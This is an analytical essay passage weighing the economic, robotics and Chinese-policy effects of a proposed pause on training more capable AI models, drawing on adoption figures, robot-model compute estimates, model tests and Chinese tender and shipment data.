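Suppose existing models could eventually raise output per worker by 9%, about what Anthropic's lower estimate comes to over ten years. Suppose also that firms would achieve three percentage points of that within three years without a pause, and four if a pause funded a large push on deployment. The pause would then add one percentage point, but the economy would lose the gains that better models would have produced during those three years and later.

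The actual size of that one point could depend on what holds firms back. If they want to use AI more but can't get enough computing capacity, as seems to be true of Anthropic's customers, the chips that a pause frees would help directly. If firms are slow because they have to retrain staff and reorganise their work, extra chips would make little difference.

The history of earlier technologies suggests that firms take a long time to reorganise around them. According to the White House chapter, many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If AI follows the same course, firms will still be far from using the full potential of today's models in three years, but redirected money might not speed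 them up much in that time.

Large companies are at least buying more AI. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had reached that level.

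For a company of that size, $100,000 might pay for one department's use. Only about 250 customers had spent $10 million or more, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. This fits the view that most firms still use AI lightly. But the figures measure spending, and don't show whether light users have found no good use for AI or just haven't got round to using it more.

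### Would better models fix slow adoption?

A firm may use AI lightly because the models aren't reliable enough for its most valuable work. In that case, stopping training would leave that problem unsolved. The Decoder reports that complex tasks offer the largest time savings, but that Claude fails at them more often. Through the API, its success rate drops to 50% for tasks that would take about three and a half hours.

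People using the Claude.ai chatbot do much better. Anthropic estimates that their success rate would stay above 50% until tasks take about 19 hours. Its researchers think this is because users can correct Claude as it works and try again. If they're right, firms could get a lot more out of existing models by having people step in at the right moments.

The two groups probably bring different tasks, however, so human help may not explain the whole gap. Human help also takes time, and a business that wants to automate a job completely can't have an employee watching every step. For that business, a more reliable model would be worth much more than a better procedure.

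Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that further scaling will bring groundbreaking benefits where models are already quite helpful. He compares language models to passenger aircraft. In the 1960s many people expected planes to keep getting faster, but supersonic travel cost too much and never became common, and planes today still look much like the Boeing 747. The cost of training models is growing about fivefold each year, and at some point the improvement may no longer justify the expense.

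In one of Raffel's examples, a programmer asked Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, and ended up changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also cites reports that recent open models, small enough to run on modest consumer hardware, are useful coding assistants and come close to the best closed models of late 2025.

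These are anecdotes and informed guesses, and Raffel presents them that way. Better models may matter most for tasks firms haven't yet tried to hand over, which are hard to judge from present use. The aircraft comparison also weakens the case for a compulsory pause, because airlines turned down supersonic planes without a ban. If existing models are good enough, customers will stop paying for better ones and the laboratories will have to slow down. Customers who keep paying presumably expect something that existing models don't give them.

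That reasoning is only about economics. A company might find a more capable model well worth buying even if the model created risks for everyone else, and in that case the safety argument for a pause would still hold.

### Cheap models and the income from new ones

Deployment depends on cheap models, which developers often make by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can learn much of the stronger model's skill on particular tasks while costing a fraction as much to run. During a pause on more capable models, developers could keep distilling today's best models, and they might need years to transfer everything those models can do. But without stronger models to distill, the quality of cheap models would eventually level off.

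Prices could keep falling for some time. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. If that trend continued through a three-year pause on training more capable models, developers could match today's performance with about one twenty-third of the compute by the end. Some of the past improvement probably came from work on frontier models, so the rate might slow. Raffel would like researchers to put more effort into shrinking models that are already good enough.

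AI labs may also need new models to maintain their revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express. A more capable model can raise revenue by doing work that customers previously did themselves. But revenue also grows when more people find uses for an existing model, and these totals don't separate the two effects.

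Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of the risk. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He blames a period when its models were less useful than its rivals', along with customers' dislike of several versions of Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

If he is right, customers move to whoever has the better model, so a laboratory that paused alone could lose business fast. The episode is much weaker evidence about a pause that covered every laboratory, because no rival could then offer anything better. Total spending on AI might still grow more slowly without new models, but one company's weak quarter isn't enough to estimate by how much.

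Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI argues that most business customers don't use the newest models, and she told PYMNTS that a lack of newer models won't stop businesses from adopting AI. She also thinks a slowdown would help the leading laboratories, since they would save billions on training and might get regulations that hurt cheaper open and Chinese competitors. But the five customers that provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue may be harder to satisfy with old models.

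Her argument also poses a problem for the proposal, because if firms would adopt AI at the same pace with or without new models, a pause would neither slow adoption nor speed it up.

### The cost to young workers

Pausing training wouldn't protect people from losing work to existing models, and faster deployment could bring those losses sooner. The White House chapter cites a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment was falling among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. If firms hire fewer beginners, they may save money now but run short of experienced staff later.

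The evidence is mixed. The same chapter cites work by Gimbel and colleagues that found no correlation between exposure to AI and unemployment. Johnston and Makridis found that employment fell in sectors where AI can directly replace people, but rose in sectors that rely on tasks AI can help with. Overall US unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025. The national rate can be that low even when the job market is bad for one age group, and a fall in entry-level hiring can have causes other than AI.

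The White House chapter suggests that employment could rise through Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of a resource after they learn to use it more efficiently. This requires AI to make workers more productive, firms to pass the savings on as lower prices, and customers to buy much more in response. If AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 20%, customers have to buy at least 25% more of it before employment recovers. That seems plausible for software, where many potential customers can't afford what they want. It seems less likely for payroll processing, because companies have little reason to run payroll more often when it gets cheaper.

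A pause could help young workers. Colleges and employers could plan training around models whose abilities stayed roughly the same for several years, instead of guessing which skills the next model will replace. This would help only if they used the time to train people, and they would have less time if the programme spent all the money on faster deployment.

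## Whether robots need larger frontier models

Robots can keep improving during a pause only if they don't depend on the models it holds back, and for the most part they don't yet. The best-known robot systems run on small models, and their developers lack robot data more than chips. In 2026, however, researchers have been testing general-purpose models as robot controllers, and newer models generally do better than older ones. If that trend continues, a pause could slow robotics much more than it would have a year or two ago.

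### How a robot model works

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a plate on the stove. The most common design for such a robot is a vision-language-action model (VLA). The robot's cameras send pictures to a vision-language model, which also receives the instruction. That model has learned from large collections of images and text, so it can tell a plate from a stove. It sends its interpretation as a list of numbers to a second network, called the action expert, which turns them into movements of the arm and gripper. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the plate is on the stove.

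Some action experts produce movements one piece at a time, much as a language model produces words. Others use diffusion, which starts from random movements and repeatedly adjusts them until they form a plausible motion. In the 2026 talk *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jun Jin, a roboticist at the University of Alberta, rates diffusion as much better for robots with many joints.

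The action expert has to learn from examples of movement. Most come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. The action expert learns to issue similar commands when similar images appear. Developers add reinforcement learning and practice in simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage. To stay upright, a humanoid also needs a motion controller that adjusts its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second.

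Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, released π0, one of the best-known VLAs, in October 2024 and its successor, π0.5, in April 2025. Jin puts π0's training set at 19.4 million recorded movements, about 95% of them from real robots the company ran itself. He seems to have calculated this total from a public collection of 970,000 recordings, which he says made up about 5% of the data. The total is rough because 5% of the data may not mean 5% of the recordings.

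Figure, which makes humanoid robots, followed with Helix in February 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model that specialises in physical scenes, can instead plan a task and leave the movements to a separate robot model. Jin lists its 2025 and 2026 versions, along with π0.5, among the systems whose developers seek data beyond robot recordings. His examples of such data include videos of people at work, questions about where objects are, and exercises in judging whether a task has succeeded.

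### Why larger language models have helped so little

In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published ameliakmichael's essay *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, which describes the link between robotics and frontier models as weak. Robotics companies have borrowed from language models the idea of training on ever more data, and they use vision-language models to understand commands and scenes. But small, openly available models already do this well enough. Once a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a better grasp of language doesn't necessarily improve how the robot moves. New frontier models therefore haven't had a dramatic effect on robots.

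The history of the field supports this. In 2023 Google researchers built PaLM-E, a robot model with 562 billion parameters. Later developers used much smaller models, and the vision-language part of π0 has only 3 billion parameters. Jin attributes the change to data from actual robots, which turned out to matter more than the general knowledge in a huge model.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many robot models that handle objects. The table compares four of them with Grok 4, a frontier model xAI released in July 2025. Compute is in units of 10²² arithmetic operations.

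| Model | Released | Parameters in the vision-language part | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | July 2023 | 12 or 55 billion | 57 | 0.11% |
| OpenVLA (Stanford and others) | June 2024 | about 7 billion | 11 | 0.02% |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | October 2024 | 3 billion | 6.1 | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure) | February 2025 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 0.02% |
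| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | – | 50,000 | 100% |

Across Epoch AI's full dataset, which ends in mid-2025, the largest models of this kind typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be holding them back. A training run the size of Grok 4's uses enough compute to train about 8,000 models like π0.5. A pause would therefore mainly free up compute, which robot developers don't need much of.

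A made-up example shows why a better planner may add so little. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the robot's planner picks the right action 98% of the time and its gripper carries it out 80% of the time. The robot would finish the task in about 9% of attempts. A perfect planner would raise that only to 11%, while a gripper that worked 98% of the time would raise it to 67%.

However, Jin also thinks the usual design wastes much of what the vision-language model can do, because all its output has to reach the action expert through one list of numbers. If he's right, small models may look sufficient partly because current robots can't use anything better. A design that passes more information between the two networks might benefit from a more capable model. This limit may therefore be specific to the robots companies have built so far, and it could change without any new discovery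 about language models.

### General-purpose models at the controls

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues ran some tests without a specialised robot model. They connected Claude, GPT and Gemini models to several machines, including a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and varied how much of the work each model had to do itself.

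The models mostly failed when they controlled the arm directly. They had to do kitchen tasks such as moving a plate to the stove, choosing each small movement from camera images and readings of the force on the gripper. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones, which is progress that the completion rate doesn't measure.

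Legged robots were harder still. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. Several could write a short program that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. In the tests of direct control, the researchers paused the simulation between a model's responses, which isn't possible with a real robot. Controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

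Models did far better when they supervised a VLA and let it control the movements. On tasks the VLA could already do, supervision made results worse. Older models ruined most of its work by interfering, while with the best new ones it did almost as well as it did alone. On tasks the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest models made a real improvement. Newer models were also better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail.

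Suppose the planner in the ten-step example uses that ability to notice each failed grip and try once more, and the plate is still within reach. Each action now works 96% of the time instead of 80%, and the robot finishes the whole task in 54% of attempts instead of 9%, with the same gripper. A capable planner can therefore make up for an unreliable gripper, provided that mistakes don't break anything.

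Progress was uneven, though. On eleven tests of navigation with the four-legged robot, scores hardly moved between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, then jumped to 54 out of 100 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at correcting its own turns but worse at getting around walls it couldn't see. So a robotics company couldn't count on each new frontier model to improve its machines.

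In *Robot-Use Agents* (September 2026), MIT researcher Phillip Isola goes further than Berman and colleagues. He writes that the old objections to language models as robot controllers (they respond too slowly, judge space badly and don't understand physical causes) are "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. He relies partly on recent demonstrations, which are weaker evidence than repeated tests, and he accepts that these models still perform far worse than systems built for a particular robot.

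Isola is interested in how fast the ability could spread. Companies now usually fit each type of robot with its own model, which takes a lot of engineering. A general-purpose model could instead control many kinds of machine over the internet, and the owner might need only a software update that gives the model access to the machine's sensors and motors. Delays and unreliability are still problems, especially where a mistake could injure someone, but he suspects engineers can overcome both.

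His argument could support the proposal or count against it. Fable and Astra already exist, so a pause on more capable models would leave them available. If they are nearly good enough, robot companies could spend the pause improving the software around them and deploying them widely. If they fall well short, the pause would delay the better models that robots need. Nobody has shown which is true, and the Anthropic tests don't settle it because they covered older models.

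### How a later model could overtake today's robotics

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay doesn't treat the weak link as permanent. Its author thinks that above some level of ability, a frontier model might improve robots very quickly, by a different route from the one robotics companies are now taking. The model would either control robots itself, probably by instructing simpler movement models, or help researchers train much better robot models.

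Larger frontier models could help robotics by improving simulation. Friction is hard to simulate, so a robot hand trained in simulation to hold delicate objects often fails with real ones, and companies have to add recordings from the real world. A very capable model might work out the missing physics and build far more realistic simulations.

A better model might also infer robot commands from video. The internet has plenty of footage of people cooking and cleaning, but the footage doesn't record which commands would make a robot's joints do the same thing. ameliakmichael gives a partial current example, in which Figure reports training a robot to navigate using only video from people's own viewpoint. But Figure seems to have collected that video for the purpose, and the systems that moved the robot's body still relied on teleoperation and simulation.

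A more capable model might also invent better training methods. Berman and colleagues ran a small test of this, giving models a graphics chip and four hours to train controllers for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent controllers, and within the Claude family results improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and again with Mythos Preview. Standing and balancing in simulation is much simpler than washing dishes, but models are getting better at training robots, which they used to do poorly.

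However, ameliakmichael points out that AI coding agents have become very useful in neighbouring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics. Perhaps no amount of intelligence can replace slow, boring data collection in the real world. Or companies may build human-level robots by scaling up today's vision-language-action models before frontier models can help much. In either case, a pause would do little to slow robotics.

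But if a breakthrough does depend on better frontier models, a pause would delay it, and money for teleoperation might go into a method that a later model makes obsolete. A pause would also alter the overhang, because companies would keep building robots throughout it. The first more capable model afterwards could then take control of many of those robots through the kind of software update Isola describes, which could suddenly make them much more useful or more dangerous.

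### What more money could buy

Robot data is expensive to collect but affordable. If each of the 19.4 million recordings in Jin's estimate for π0 took a minute, and an operator and robot together cost $50 an hour, collecting them would have taken about 320,000 hours and cost about $16 million. At that rate, $10 billion would buy roughly 600 times as much data.

Spending the money would be harder. Ten billion dollars would pay for 200 million hours, or a year of full-time work by 100,000 people with 100,000 robots. Somebody would have to build the robots, hire and train the operators, and find enough different kitchens, workshops and hospitals for them to work in. China has started on this, and Jin mentions 40 training centres there with local government funding. He also mentions UMI, a handheld gripper that lets people record movements without a robot. It is simpler than teleoperation, but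 he calls it unstable.

Variety may matter more than the number of hours. Jin lists seven things that can differ between a robot's training and its work: the objects, the scene, the robot's body, its gripper or tool, the task, the wording of the instruction, and physical behaviour such as friction. Ten versions of each would make ten million combinations. A good model wouldn't need to see them all, because it could apply what it learned from one to another. Jin doubts that current robot models do this well enough, and says even a slight change can turn a familiar task into one outside the model's training.

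Two of his own projects show the difficulty. In one, he and his colleagues took a model that had learned to grasp objects and steered its movements around obstacles it had never seen, without retraining it. But if they steered too weakly, the arm didn't move far enough, and if they steered too hard, its movements became distorted. They could adjust movements the model had learned but couldn't get it to produce a kind of movement missing from its training.

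In the other, Jin and two colleagues used recordings of people doing everyday activities to help train surgical robots, because surgical data is scarce and raises safety and ethical problems. The recordings helped when the everyday activity involved motions similar to those in the surgical task. Otherwise they helped little or not at all. Spending heavily on general household data might therefore not help a robot with a very different job.

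Jin concludes that robot models haven't yet reached the size at which broad new abilities would appear, as they did in language models, citing a scorecard of predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in January 2026. He thinks nobody knows how much data that would take, or whether robotics follows the same pattern. He thinks robots should keep learning from their own experience after training, because the real world presents an endless range of situations.

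The venture capital firm a16z is more hopeful. It argues that VLAs and related approaches have advanced enough in the past eighteen months that they "could soon enter a scaling regime of their own", meaning that more data and compute would predictably bring better robots. This is a prediction rather than a measured result, and it comes from a firm that invests in technology companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay, which is also open to rapid progress, says that standard scaling laws for robotics don't exist yet.

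Without such a law, nobody can predict what $10 billion would achieve. A language model developer can train a few small models and use them to estimate how well a larger one will do before paying for it. A robotics company that multiplied its data by 600 couldn't know in advance whether it would get a robot that works in any kitchen or one that works very well only in the kitchens where it trained.

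More funding can also improve dexterity by paying for better hands and touch sensors, and lower the price of robots through mass production. Reliability takes longer to improve. If a robot fails once in 100 tries, a company needs about 300 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a new version fails less often. To establish a failure rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Extra robots can run these trials in parallel, but engineers still have to find out why failures happened and test again after every change.

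### Could robots keep the economy growing during a pause?

Two writers disagreed on an online forum in 2026 about how much growth robots could provide during a pause. In an essay, one had compared pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. He expected AI to become the source of nearly all growth, so that stopping it would amount to stopping technology in general.

A commenter replied that growth would rise to "comfortably above 5%/year" even if AI intelligence stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would keep adapting it to uses like robotics. In his view, current models are already intelligent enough to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and the remaining problems are expensive but ordinary: companies have to choose which robots to mass-produce, teach them particular jobs, and perhaps wait for chips that use less energy. Even with a pause by 2027, he expected robots to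 replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030.

The essayist didn't expect that with or without a pause, at least if it means robots fully taking over a tenth of the physical work that people in the United States did by hand at the start of 2026. He also thought the commenter had the wrong kind of pause in mind. As he understood it, most advocates want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would make chips more expensive for robotics companies too, both for training and for simulation. He agreed that this would slow robotics less than language models, since robotics is mainly short of data. But simulation is one of the main ways to produce that data, and it needs a lot of computing.

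Epoch AI's figures suggest that a cap on the size of training runs would hardly affect robotics for now. The largest robot models in its dataset used about an eighth of GPT-4's training compute, and π0.5 used less than 1%. Epoch AI's trend line shows the compute of leading robot models growing about 4.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, they would reach GPT-4's level in early 2027 and Grok 4's in 2029. A cap at the level of today's best models would therefore not constrain robotics for most of a three-year pause, whereas a limit on chip production would affect it from the start.

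The commenter's growth forecast looks too high if it rests on robots alone. If manual work makes up a third of all labour, robots take over a tenth of it at little cost, and the people they replace find equally productive jobs, the economy has about 3% more labour. In the equation behind Sytsma's growth model, that raises output by about 2%, or 0.7 percentage points a year over three years. To lift growth from 2% to above 5%, robots would have to spread several times faster, or AI software would have to supply most of the gain. The commenter gave no date for the faster growth, so he may have had a later period in mind.

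While general-purpose AI improves quickly, a robot maker has a reason to wait a year or two before settling on a design, because later models may learn new jobs faster. A pause would weaken that reason. A company that knew its robots would use roughly the same models for three years could commit to a factory sooner, and mass production would lower the price. This may be the most useful thing a pause could do for robotics, and it costs nothing, but it depends on companies believing that the pause will last.

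Robots might not need larger frontier models. Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who has written about ways to slow AI, thinks it is misleading to call any of those ways a pause. He doubts that even the best policies could delay superhuman AI by more than a couple of years. A factory that takes two years to build and several more to pay for itself would be a poor investment if it depended on a pause that short.

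### The investors in world models

Some of the money diverted from language models would probably go to companies that build world models. A robot with a world model can predict the results of several possible movements, such as whether a cup will slide, tip over or come up with the hand, and then choose the movement with the best predicted result. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon sees world models as a faster and cheaper path to useful robots, according to Fortune. He compares them to the general sense of balance that lets a person with a sore knee adjust their walk without thinking.

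Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. He objects to language models on scientific grounds, arguing that a model trained to predict words is the wrong starting point for acting in the world. That argument is not evidence that larger language models are dangerous, and someone worried about dangerous AI might find a machine that plans well in the physical world more alarming than a chatbot.

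Recent results are some evidence against LeCun's view, and Isola includes his doubts about physical understanding among the objections that newer models are beginning to overcome. But a 5.5% success rate at moving kitchen objects hardly refutes him, and the best results in Anthropic's tests still depended on a separate model that had learned from robots.

The term "world model" covers many things that have little to do with robots. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, divides the field into renderers, which make convincing pictures of a virtual world; simulators, which reproduce its physical structure; and planners, which work out what a robot or agent should do. She considers renderers the most commercially viable today, but says they can't teach robots much. Kindred Ventures, which invests in the field, has backed a video game company called Overworld, a company that models the weather,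 and a company that designs chips. Moving $1 billion from language models into world models might therefore do very little for robotics.

World models could also bring back the need for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robots that Meta released in June 2025, used 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than half as many as π0.5. Cosmos-Predict1 predicts what will happen by generating video, and a version fine-tuned on robot data used about 60 times as many operations as Meta's model. If the video approach becomes dominant, the chips that a pause frees would be more useful to robotics than they are now.

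LeCun's reasons for leaving language models would hold even if frontier training were safe, and investors who find them convincing can already fund his company without a pause. To increase that funding, a pause would have to change what the other investors do with their money, and while some of them might buy shares in robot companies, others might just keep it.

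## China's policy of putting AI to use and building robots

The Chinese government has made using AI and building robots national priorities and backs both with public money, so China is the closest large example of the spending the proposal favours. But Chinese laboratories have kept training large models throughout, so China's experience can show the effects of government support for deployment and robotics but not the effects of pausing training.

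### AI Plus

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Under the policy, usually called AI Plus, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The State Council doesn't say what these percentages are a share of. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers, connected cars, wearables and robots, so phone replacements alone could take China a long way towards the target. Companies' use of AI seems much lower. The industry ministry reported in mid-2026 that over 30% of large Chinese companies used AI, according to Veja's *China diz já concentrar mais da metade dos robôs humanoides do mundo*.

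AI Plus covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and international cooperation. In industry, the State Council wants companies to use AI at every stage from design to service, and farms to use more robots. It also wants AI agents to take jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It promises to teach AI skills and assess the risk to employment.

Most of the policy's measures concern the conditions for using AI rather than the models themselves. The government plans to set up national bases where industries can try out AI applications, and to support firms that help others adopt AI. It also promises better datasets, clearer rules on who owns data, and more tolerance for trials that fail. Money would come from long-term state capital, public budgets and government purchasing. If firms are slow to adopt AI because they have to reorganise their work, these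 measures address the problem more directly than extra chips would. A later plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's translation.

Local governments set their own targets, which are sometimes higher. In December 2025, the Chongqing municipal government promised in *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* a rate above 70% by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027. If officials can meet such a target by counting devices, they have a reason to do so whether or not people get more work done.

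### Training continued

AI Plus also supports the work that a pause would stop. The State Council wants new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The Communist Party and the State Council again combined deployment with development in guidelines of 9 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026), the guidelines ask for full implementation of AI Plus, breakthroughs in core AI technology and more computing power.

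Chinese laboratories have kept training large language models since the policy appeared. In the months that followed, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek released V3.2. Chinese developers also make many of the leading openly available models, and they couldn't have stayed within months of the best closed models if they had stopped training.

China added deployment and robotics to its model development without giving anything up to fund them. Its policy therefore tests whether directed money can produce useful robots and wider adoption, but not whether those gains would make up for the loss of better models.

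### Public money for robots

According to *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026), China's parliament approved the five-year plan to 2030 on 12 March 2026. The plan lists robotics among the emerging industries the state wants to expand. It lists embodied AI separately, as an "industry of the future" alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion, and promises such industries more funding and ways to share risk. Planned work on embodied AI includes training sites, robot models, key components and faster commercialisation of humanoids. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators concerns robots.

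The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, interprets the plan to mean that humanoid robots will reach the market towards the end of the period. The IFR itself doesn't expect mass adoption in factories or private homes in the near or medium term.

A Reuters investigation, published in Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), reviewed nearly 1,000 public tenders. It found that China's national, provincial and local governments spent at least $230 million on humanoid robots and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the first half of 2025 and $6 million in the first half of 2024.

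Other support is harder to add up. State Grid, the state-owned power company, announced in April that it would spend about $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to inspect and maintain the grid. A technology zone in Beijing offers robot companies sales subsidies, free workspace, computing support and vouchers for data. Shenzhen's target is a cluster of more than 1,200 embodied AI companies by 2027. In June, national agencies announced that ten provinces would each have to find at least 20 sites where robots could train in real conditions.

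These sums are small compared with spending on frontier AI. If governments bought at the same rate all year, their purchases would come to less than 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research and training compute. Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to reach $2 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’* (2026). The $10 billion that might be moved from training into humanoids would therefore equal five years of Chinese sales at the 2026 level. Even an industry with China's suppliers would struggle to absorb that much money quickly.

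### Industrial robots and humanoids

China's clearest success is with ordinary industrial robots, mostly machines that repeat a programmed movement. Its factories installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). US factories installed about 38,000, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

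AI Plus explains little of this growth. The IFR's president attributes it to a robotics strategy that China began ten years ago, and the country already had more than two million factory robots in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). But China also has a huge manufacturing workforce, and it has fewer robots per worker than the United States and far fewer than South Korea, according to IFR figures reposted by Hernández Dalas (2026) in *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*.

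Humanoid robots are newer, and estimates of shipments vary widely. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 86% of them by five Chinese companies, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Global Times's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reported a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period. Estimates for 2025 are closer together, with Bank of America putting the world total at about 20,000 and Xinhua reporting 14,400 from Chinese makers.

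Definitions may explain some of the difference. Morgan Stanley thinks half-size humanoids could make up about 70% of 2026 shipments, so a count that leaves them out would be far lower. UBTech, one of the best-known makers, sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year. In September it opened a factory that can build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* (2026). At the first-half rate, a year's sales would use less than a fifth of that capacity.

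### Who buys the humanoids

Many humanoid robots are now used for entertainment, performances such as dancing, research, or collecting data to train other robots. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake these uses and become the main markets over the next five years.

The state pays for much of this. The Chinese news site The Paper examined 30 tenders for humanoid robots and found that state-owned companies paid 74% of the total value, according to VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* (2026). Another Chinese outlet, Huxiu, described an arrangement in which a local government and a robot company jointly set up a data centre for robot training. The government puts in 80–90% of the capital, and the centre then buys robots from the company.

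Suppose a city invests 9 million yuan in such a centre and the robot company invests 1 million. If the centre spends 8 million yuan on the company's robots, the company can report that amount as sales, although no independent customer has bought anything. One person close to investors told Reuters that some robot companies would lose 60–70% of their value without revenue from such data centres, according to The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality*.

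State purchases don't account for all of the industry's sales, though. AgiBot, the largest maker by Counterpoint's count, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026, more than all the government purchases Reuters found. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan (about $57 million) in the first nine months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). An analyst in that article argued that growth was shifting from demonstration orders to real commercial use. His claim is hard to check because neither company's totals separate independent customers from state-backed ones.

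### What the robots do in factories

The most detailed figures come from a workshop at the car-parts maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical, where 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts. In a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35–40 seconds per loading, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

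These figures imply very light use. At one loading per part, 60,000 parts would take 580 to 670 robot-hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15 machines. One skilled worker could load the same number of parts in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. At a 98% success rate, about 1,200 loadings would also fail, and each failure might need a person's attention.

Using the robots in the workshop still provided information that a laboratory couldn't have. When they arrived, the robots could not hold parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past kept causing problems that required new data.

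Other trials have produced better numbers, but the companies that sell the robots reported them. In one, a robot from PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks over eight hours without an error, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That run is still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 760 tasks. On a seat-belt line, the same type of robot cut the time for drilling a thread from 18 seconds to 12.9.

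Aitu, which makes robots for clothing factories, claims that its machines separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time and could pay for themselves in about 18 months. The success rate applies to one type of product and one fabric. Aitu's general manager said the robots can do single steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people.

Data collection may cost more than it appears to. At a state-funded training centre in Liuzhou, a novice operator might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement from a humanoid, and an experienced one 50. If only one attempt in 50 worked, the earlier estimate of $16 million for recreating π0's data would rise to about $800 million. This comparison is pessimistic because humanoids are harder to operate than the arms used for π0, but at that rate $10 billion would buy much less data. The centre's staff told Reuters that they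 had no clear path to profit, partly because factories pay little for the data.

### Official warnings

In November 2025, well before the share prices fell, China's main planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. More than 150 companies were making them, and a spokeswoman said a flood of "highly similar" models could squeeze out research and development, according to Business Standard's *China warns of bubble risk in booming humanoid robotics industry* (2025).

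Shares in Unitree, a humanoid robot maker, rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August 2026, then fell 55% from their peak. According to people who spoke to Reuters, regulators have since quietly held back share sales by other humanoid robot companies while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand.

In its October 2026 guidelines, Beijing told officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into new industries, and threatened to hold them responsible for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). But the same guidelines keep embodied AI among the industries due for more funding, Lianhe Zaobao reports in *中国发文推动新质生产力 盲目投资造成重大损失将追责*.

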